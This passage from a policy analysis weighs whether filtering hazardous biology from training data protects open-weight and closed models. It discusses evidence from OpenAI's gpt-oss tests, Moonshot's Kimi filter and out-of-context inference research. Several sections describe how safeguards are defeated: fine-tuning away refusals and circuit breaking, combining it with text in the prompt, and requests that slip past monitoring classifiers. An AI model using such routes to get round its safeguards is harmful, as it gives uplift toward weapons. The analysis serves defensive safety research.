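Adding circuit breaking also made the filtered models more resistant to prompts containing example questions and answers, and to attacks that directly alter the model's internal activity. Performance on the other tests was about the same. The two safeguards complement each other because filtering keeps facts out of the weights, while circuit breaking interferes with the model's use of facts in the prompt. The drawback is that a vaccine researcher who pastes in the same abstract would presumably get the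 same useless answer.

None of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt, probably because fine-tuning undoes the circuit breaking and the supplied text provides the knowledge that filtering removed. Even fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text can undo circuit breaking, so the combined attack may need hazardous text only for the prompt.

A model may need only one paper to answer a question, even if restoring the whole subject to its weights might take a large collection. This weakens the argument that the scarcity of relevant text protects filtered models.

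### Whether a person with a search tool still needs the model

In its footnote about search tools, the 2025 paper played down the danger of retrieval on the grounds that a person could use such a tool without the model.

This defence also limits the case for filtering, because filtering removes little uplift when people can easily find the facts themselves. The footnote's argument fails for facts that they struggle to find, because a model that searches better than its user could provide real uplift.

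Kyle O'Brien, the paper's lead author, withdrew the footnote's reasoning in autumn 2026. He wrote that he had given too much weight to the chatbots of summer 2025, which offered no obvious uplift to an attacker who already had search tools or relevant data. Since then he has worked with agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Although he can code, he reports "tremendous uplift" from a group of Claude agents that automate his experiments around the clock.

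His example directly challenges the footnote. O'Brien already has the skill and the sources, so by the footnote's logic the agents should add little.

The model of uplift as facts multiplied by skill also leaves out labour, so it predicts almost no uplift for a person who already has both. Suppose one stage of a project has a 10 percent chance of success per attempt, and agents let a person make five independent attempts in the time one used to take. The chance of at least one success rises from 10 to 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), although the person has learned nothing and each attempt is as likely to fail as before. Filtering reduces this kind of uplift only if the missing facts make each attempt less likely to succeed.

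It is uncertain how far O'Brien's experience carries over to biology. A coding agent can run its own experiment and read the result, often within minutes. In a laboratory, a person usually has to do the physical work, and materials and growing time limit the number of attempts. Agents would therefore save the most labour on computer work, such as searching the literature, comparing designs and analysing data. That could still matter a great deal, because many participants in the 2025 laboratory trial went wrong at a stage they could do entirely on a computer.

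The evidence from people mostly fits the footnote as of when it was written. Participants whom Zhang and colleagues gave the relevant paper did no better when they also had access to models, and the laboratory trial found no significant benefit from models in completing the core tasks. Both studies used mid-2025 models. One researcher's experience with his own software is weak evidence by comparison, but it concerns long autonomous work, which those studies barely tested.

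O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may still work for a time but will stop working as models improve. He wants developers of open-weight models to find ways to stop a model from learning the target knowledge, or from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. Circuit breaking attempts to block that reasoning, but fine-tuning removes this safeguard too easily. He now thinks his paper should have put more emphasis on the limits of filtering for open-weight models.

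### Jerry Wei's account of filtering at Anthropic

People sometimes cite a post on X by Jerry Wei, an Anthropic employee, as evidence that the company tried filtering and found it inadequate. The text circulates in copies of the post. Anthropic named Wei as a member of its Safeguards Research Team when it introduced the team, and *Jerry Wei Research Resume* lists his employment at the company as starting in April 2024. The post uses "we" to describe the company's reasoning, but it is one employee's short explanation and contains no data.

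Wei expected filtering to become less useful as AI systems use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they have learned. He added in parentheses that Anthropic had tried to filter "this kind of data as well", but that this "wasn't enough assurance against misuse". He may have meant training examples of models doing research with tools, or the material that such tools return. Either way, his remark concerns an attempt to deal with retrieval, not filtering as a whole.

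Wei is also sceptical of ordinary filtering. According to the post, removing only the information directly related to chemical and biological weapons had fairly small effects on what the models could do in those fields, and broader filtering had mixed results. Wei conceded that more research could have improved broader filtering, but he thought this would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists.

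Wei's account and the filtering experiment that Chen and colleagues published at Anthropic in 2025 could describe similar results. The filter in that experiment removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing on hazardous questions. That is a success for an experiment on whether filtering can work, but a small effect for a company that needs to be confident its model cannot help with a weapon. Wei did not say which filters, models or tests he had in mind, so we cannot tell from his account how well a better filter would work.

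Wei instead recommended Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. According to his résumé, he co-wrote the paper that introduced them, so he knows them well but is not a neutral judge. His comparison also applies mainly to closed models, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users run classifiers and has to compare filtering with weaker alternatives.

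Retrieval makes filtering redundant only if a developer's other safeguards almost never fail. When a model can search for text, the developer needs some way to stop it from misusing what it finds, such as training it to refuse or monitoring its work. A safeguard that succeeds at this should also stop the model from misusing what it has memorised. But if monitoring missed 10 percent of hazardous requests, and filtering made the answers to half of those useless, filtering would reduce the share of requests that receive useful help from 10 to 5 percent. Retrieval would reduce this benefit by an amount that depends on how often the model's searches succeed.

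### Inferring a fact that no document states

Retrieval still requires a document that contains the missing fact. A model might infer the fact without such a document if many others each contain a small clue. This is a more specific version of the objection that models can derive removed knowledge from first principles, and researchers have tested it on harmless topics.

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, call this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. "Out-of-context" means that the clues appear only in the training data and not in the prompt. Their experiments follow the same pattern:

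1. Choose a hidden fact, *z*.
2. Generate many training documents that depend on *z* but never state it.
3. Fine-tune a model on those documents.
4. Ask questions of a different kind, which the model can answer reliably only if it has inferred *z*.

In one task, the researchers hid the identities of five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, by giving each a meaningless label such as "City 50337". They then trained GPT-3.5 to predict each hidden city's distance and direction from known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away so that the model could not guess the answer from a close neighbour. The training data contained 5,045 examples for each hidden city, with some random error added to the distances.

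When the researchers then asked which city a label stood for, the model gave the right name 56 percent of the time on average. It also gave an average probability of 57 percent to the right local food when the other options came from neighbouring countries. To answer the food question, it had to work out the location and combine it with what it already knew about the country. It did this without writing out its reasoning or seeing examples in the prompt.

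Similarly, a developer could filter out every statement of a hazardous fact but leave behind evidence for it. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of evidence that might remain in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols. Even removing most of the clues might not prevent a model from inferring the fact. Three exact distances normally determine a point on the globe, so in principle a filter could delete 99 percent of the 5,045 examples and the rest would still determine the answer. A model would probably need many more than three distances, but the researchers did not test how few would be enough.

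Other facts take much more evidence to infer. In another task, the models had to infer how often a biased coin lands heads. Distinguishing a 70 percent chance of heads from an 80 percent chance with 90 percent confidence takes at least 122 flips. If a filter left only 20 flips, even a perfect reasoner could not reliably tell the two apart. Clues about biology are probably more like coin flips than exact distances, because experiments are noisy and their results depend on conditions. Filtering should therefore work better against facts that can be inferred only from a lot of weak evidence.

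The city task is also easier than inferring removed biology because GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris, including its location and food, and the training data hid only the connection between Paris and a label. A well-filtered model would have to infer a fact it had never encountered under any name.

A task with mathematical functions is somewhat closer to discovery. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 on pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, and asked it to write down the rule connecting them, here dividing by three and rounding down. It found most of the simple rules, including some with unusual constants, such as adding 883, but struggled with more complex rules that combined multiplication and addition. However, the model already knew arithmetic and could check a simple rule against thousands of examples. In biology, a model would rarely have such complete background knowledge or such clean examples.

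Treutlein and colleagues found that performance varied widely and was sensitive to the wording of prompts, especially when the hidden fact was complex. They judged that the models of the time were unlikely to show this ability in safety-relevant situations, which would require much more complex reasoning. They also built their training sets to reveal a particular fact, whereas in real pretraining data, relevant clues are mixed in with many irrelevant documents. They add that the variety of real data could help inference as well as hinder it.

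### Larger models and written reasoning

Larger models may be better at combining clues. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three of them, GPT-4 was no better at the training task, so its advantage did not come just from learning the examples more accurately. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and OpenAI does not disclose enough about them to show that size caused the difference. The researchers also got similar results on one task with Llama 3, so the ability is not limited to OpenAI's models.

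This seems to conflict with the finding in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, but both could be true. That study measured how well models predicted general medical text, most of which contains details that can't be inferred from other subjects. A larger model could become better at inferring the few facts that the remaining text strongly implies, while falling further behind an unfiltered model on everything else. The models in the study were also much weaker than GPT-3.5, so they may have been unable to infer much of what was removed.

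For biosecurity, the average gap may matter less than which facts a model can infer. If a project depends on one fact that the harmless literature strongly implies, a large average gap would make the safeguard look more effective than it is.

Treutlein and colleagues also did not let the models write a chain of thought, which reasoning models rely on. When they put up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, again without a chain of thought, the model did worse. They suggest testing whether written reasoning would change this. It probably would for the city task, since a model with the distances in its prompt could work through the geometry step by step and check its answer against each distance.

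Written reasoning would also let a model combine retrieval with inference. It could search for a few relevant papers, compare their results and propose an explanation that appears in none of them, instead of absorbing thousands of clues during training. Filtering the training data would not remove those papers from the internet. However, the model would have to infer that a fact existed before looking for evidence of it, whereas the researchers in these experiments always supplied the question.

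## What developers of released models have done and reported

The experiments that compared filtered and unfiltered models used small models that had not learned to reason at length. Released models are far more capable, but their developers publish much less about what they removed from the training data. The most informative case is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models that OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI filtered the models' training data and then tried to measure how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one.

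### The gpt-oss filter

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and uses about 5 billion of them for each token. It is much better at reasoning than at recall, and the argument against filtering is mostly about models like this. OpenAI reports in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* that the model solved 95.8 percent of the AIME 2024 mathematics problems without tools. Without web search, it answered 16.8 percent of the short factual questions in SimpleQA correctly and 78.2 percent incorrectly.

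OpenAI removed harmful text from the pretraining data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. GPT-4o came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model, so OpenAI presumably designed the filters to limit the facts a model could recall. OpenAI also reports in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that it cut several biology-related datasets by about half. It does not say how much text the filters removed, what rules they followed or how often they were wrong. It mentions the filters only in connection with pretraining, although it later trained the models on science problems too.

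The filter did not obviously harm gpt-oss-120b's medical knowledge. On HealthBench, which tests models on conversations about health, it came close to OpenAI's closed model o3 and clearly beat the smaller o4-mini. Either the filter was precise enough to leave medical knowledge intact, or it removed too little to have much effect.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers of open models often test whether the released version refuses dangerous requests, but an attacker can train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore simulated an attack on gpt-oss by a technically skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. It assumed the group could gather biological data and train an existing model further, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI removed the larger gpt-oss model's refusals, then used reinforcement learning to improve it on biological tasks, giving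 it web access during training.

OpenAI compared the result with o3 and three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking). It wanted to know whether gpt-oss could reach "High", the level at which a model gives novices enough help to create known biological threats.

The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on the test of tacit knowledge and below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. In a wider assessment that included manual probing, SecureBio rated it below o3 in reliability and depth. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss was also below High.

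OpenAI also judged that the release would add little to what open models already offered, because on most tests at least one of them scored about as well. If anything, the comparison overstated what gpt-oss added, since OpenAI did not give the other open models the same extra training. But small additions can accumulate. If each of five successive releases beat the best existing open model by three points, each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, yet the total gain would be 15 points. OpenAI warns about this in its study and recommends that developers consider absolute risk as well.

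The fine-tuned model did well on long questions about biological threats, which require a lot of specialised knowledge, but fell short of experts at debugging laboratory protocols. One would not expect this pattern from a filter that removed facts and left skill intact. One of the debugging tests, TroubleshootingBench, uses 52 protocols that scientists wrote from their own practice and that are not available online. Each question describes a failed result, and the model must find the mistake. OpenAI set its threshold at 36.4 percent, the 80th percentile among 12 experts, and no model reached it.

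There are at least three possible explanations. The filter may have removed too little. The model may have looked up the missing facts, since OpenAI attributes most of its improvement in biology to browsing and the loss of refusals. Or TroubleshootingBench may depend on unpublished practical experience, in which case it too tests rare knowledge. Filtering may have reduced gpt-oss's skill at troubleshooting, but even before the extra training it did significantly better on TroubleshootingBench than the other open models.

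OpenAI also had the model answer each question several times and took the most common answer. This did not improve its scores on tacit knowledge or troubleshooting. Voting corrects random slips but cannot supply a fact the model lacks, so the result fits the view that the model was limited mainly by missing knowledge. It would also fit if the model kept making the same reasoning error.

OpenAI's researchers doubt that reasoning is the main source of danger. They write in their list of limitations that "many harmful capabilities come from synthesizing world knowledge, rather than reasoning", and suggest that further pretraining, for example on the documents their filter had removed, might have made the model more dangerous. They did not test this, which leaves a gap in their worst-case test of a filtered model. An attacker would have to find such documents, but OpenAI presumably still had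 them.

### Why the test cannot isolate the filter

OpenAI did not train an otherwise identical version of gpt-oss on unfiltered data. The models it used for comparison differed in size, training data and methods, and some could not browse. Any of these differences could hide a benefit of filtering or create the appearance of one. The test therefore estimates how dangerous the released model could become, but it can't show whether filtering reduced that danger.

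OpenAI could have afforded to train an unfiltered twin of a gpt-oss model. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $8.4 million at $4 an hour. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needed slightly more than a tenth of that time, so an unfiltered version would have cost roughly $0.9 million, plus the cost of the later reasoning training. OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations. None of the recommendations that the model card describes concerns the filter.

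OpenAI published one comparison that bears on its data choices. Its closed model o4-mini performs about as well as gpt-oss on general tests of science and mathematics, but OpenAI had halved the biology datasets for gpt-oss and not for o4-mini, so its researchers expected o4-mini to be better at biology. After they gave o4-mini the same training against refusals, the two models' biology scores were similar. The researchers concluded that the reduction had no substantial effect and that filtering had not produced "easy wins". O'Brien has contrasted the positive results of *Deep Ignorance* with OpenAI's negative ones, probably with this comparison in mind.

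The comparison is weak evidence against filtering because it mainly tests the halving of datasets. Suppose that a fact appears in *n* documents and that each document has an even chance of staying in. The chance that the fact disappears completely is

0.5ⁿ

Removing a random half of a dataset's documents has a 50 percent chance of eliminating a fact that appears in one document, a 12.5 percent chance for a fact in three, and about a 0.1 percent chance for a fact in ten. Halving a dataset therefore leaves in nearly everything that several authors have written about, whereas a good filter is meant to remove every copy. Filtering was similarly ineffective when Roland and colleagues labelled only half of their training data.

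OpenAI built the filter for GPT-4o and may also have applied it to o4-mini, in which case the comparison provides no evidence about the effect of removing hazardous documents. If o4-mini was not filtered, the comparison suggests that a filter already in use at a leading company had little effect, which would be more worrying. However, other differences between the two models could have offset a real loss of capability from filtering.

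### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provides a better comparison, although it concerns hacking. In October 2026 the company introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would push hacking ability beyond the existing frontier. OpenAI's second test for gpt-oss is similar, in that both companies judge a release partly by what it adds to existing capabilities.

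The drop in the model's hacking score from 90.5 to 81.0 percent doubled the share of tasks it failed. Harder tasks might have shown a larger difference, because the higher score was already close to the maximum. The loss would also compound over an attack with several stages. If an attack had five stages and the model's chance of completing each one equalled its test score, its chance of completing all five would fall from 61 percent (0.905⁵) to 35 percent (0.81⁵). An attacker who could retry each stage would lose much less.

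Moonshot removed hacking material late in training, from the midtraining data and the reinforcement learning environments (the sets of tasks a model is trained on), according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so whatever Kimi K3 learned about hacking during pretraining was probably still in the weights. Rathi and Radford found late filtering much less effective, so a modest effect is unsurprising.

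Removing practice tasks is the measure most relevant to reasoning because it withholds practice at using facts, rather than the facts themselves, as document filtering does. A biosecurity version would leave out exercises in which a model plans or troubleshoots hazardous laboratory work. This would target skill directly, which none of the biology experiments attempted.

It is unclear how well that would work. Moonshot's figures combine the two removals, so the effect of each is unknown. The new model still beat its predecessor at hacking, which suggests that much of the skill carried over from ordinary programming. Skill at laboratory troubleshooting could likewise carry over from harmless laboratory exercises unless the developer removed those too, which would make the model less useful to biologists.

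Neither The News International nor The Indian Express mentions a filter for biology. Regulation may have made hacking a more urgent concern than biology. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that help find software flaws.

### What developers disclose and omit

The table compares what is public about the two released models with the account that O'Brien and colleagues gave of their research models.

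| | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro | *Deep Ignorance* models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the filter | Weapons-related material, especially biology | Hacking | Hazardous biology |
| Stage of training | Pretraining | Midtraining and reinforcement learning | Pretraining and midtraining |
| Amount removed | Not disclosed, apart from the halved datasets | Not in the press reports | 8.42 percent of pretraining documents with the strong filter |
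| Accuracy of the filter | Not disclosed | Not in the press reports | Published |
| Comparison with an unfiltered version | None | One internal test | Many tests |
| Test of laboratory troubleshooting | Yes, but with no unfiltered version | None reported | None |

No column has both an unfiltered version and a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and both are needed to determine whether filtering reduces help with troubleshooting. OpenAI had the tests and Moonshot had the paired models, so each is feasible for a large developer.

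Information about closed models is also scarce. OpenAI's reuse of the GPT-4o filters shows that it had filtered at least one closed model's training data for such material, but not how well the filtering worked. For Anthropic, the public evidence is the small experiment by Chen and colleagues and Jerry Wei's post, which gives no figures. In autumn 2026, O'Brien had the impression that developers of open-weight models had barely begun to invest even in filtering.

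Some secrecy is justified, because an attacker could use a complete list of removed documents as a reading list. But that risk does not justify withholding the share of text removed at each stage, or the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model on the same harmless troubleshooting test. Developers should also report both scores with and without web browsing. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a model knows the facts, makes up for missing facts by reasoning, or looks them up.

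### Two versions of a closed model

The arrangement that Li and colleagues recommended for unlearning, with a treated model for the public and a fuller one for vetted users, suits filtering equally well. The developer of a closed model could provide the fuller version in several ways:

- Pretrain two models, one on filtered data and one on all the data. This is the simplest method but nearly doubles the largest cost.
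- Pretrain one model with a removable module for each hazardous subject, as Roland and colleagues did on a small scale, and switch the module on for approved users.
- Pretrain a filtered model, then make a copy and train it further on the removed documents.
- Keep a single filtered model and let approved users connect it to a private database of the removed documents.

The third method benefits from a weakness of filtering, which is that fine-tuning can cheaply restore the removed knowledge. This is a problem for the developer of an open-weight model, but it would let the developer of a closed model produce the fuller version for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. The developer also already has the removed documents, which an attacker would have to find. The copy might still be worse than a model trained on the documents from the start, since the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues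 had not fully matched unfiltered models after fine-tuning.

A database gives the developer finer control. The developer could grant a laboratory access to a single subject, record which documents each user's model retrieves, and withdraw access without changing the weights. Judging by the open-book test, a filtered model would use the documents almost as well as an unfiltered one. But circuit breaking would interfere with this, so approved users would need a copy without it.

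With any of these methods, the public version keeps its general skill at planning and troubleshooting, so a novice who has found the right papers could still ask it for help with them. Anthropic restricts access to the skill as well as the facts by offering Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users. This also prevents students, doctors and programmers who have no interest in weapons from using the model's reasoning.

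The people most likely to pass vetting are trained scientists, who could also do the most with the missing facts. Checking an applicant's employer and stated purpose would exclude most outsiders but might not catch a malicious insider, so the developer would still need to monitor how approved users work with the fuller version.

### What filtering adds where a developer monitors use

When a developer already monitors use with classifiers, data filtering helps mainly if a hazardous request gets past them and the model lacks the facts to answer it well. But the requests most likely to get past a classifier look like ordinary laboratory questions, and answering those depends least on the removed facts.

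Suppose ten hazardous requests get through: eight because they look ordinary, and two that are openly hazardous but use a trick. If filtering spoiled the answer to one request of each kind, eight would still succeed. The more someone misusing the model needs general troubleshooting, the more the two safeguards miss the same requests.

Filtering adds more protection when monitoring is absent. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could run it without classifiers, as with an open-weight model. The model would still lack the removed facts until the thief restored them or looked them up. An employee with direct access to the weights could also avoid the public product's monitoring.

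Removing hazardous knowledge from the public model could also make monitoring less of a burden on honest users. The developer could let its classifiers pass more borderline questions, because a mistake would reveal less. A biology student might then get an answer about ordinary virology that a stricter classifier would have blocked. The developer would have to check that mistakes reveal less even with the model's search tools switched on, since looser classifiers would not be justified if the model could find the missing documents.
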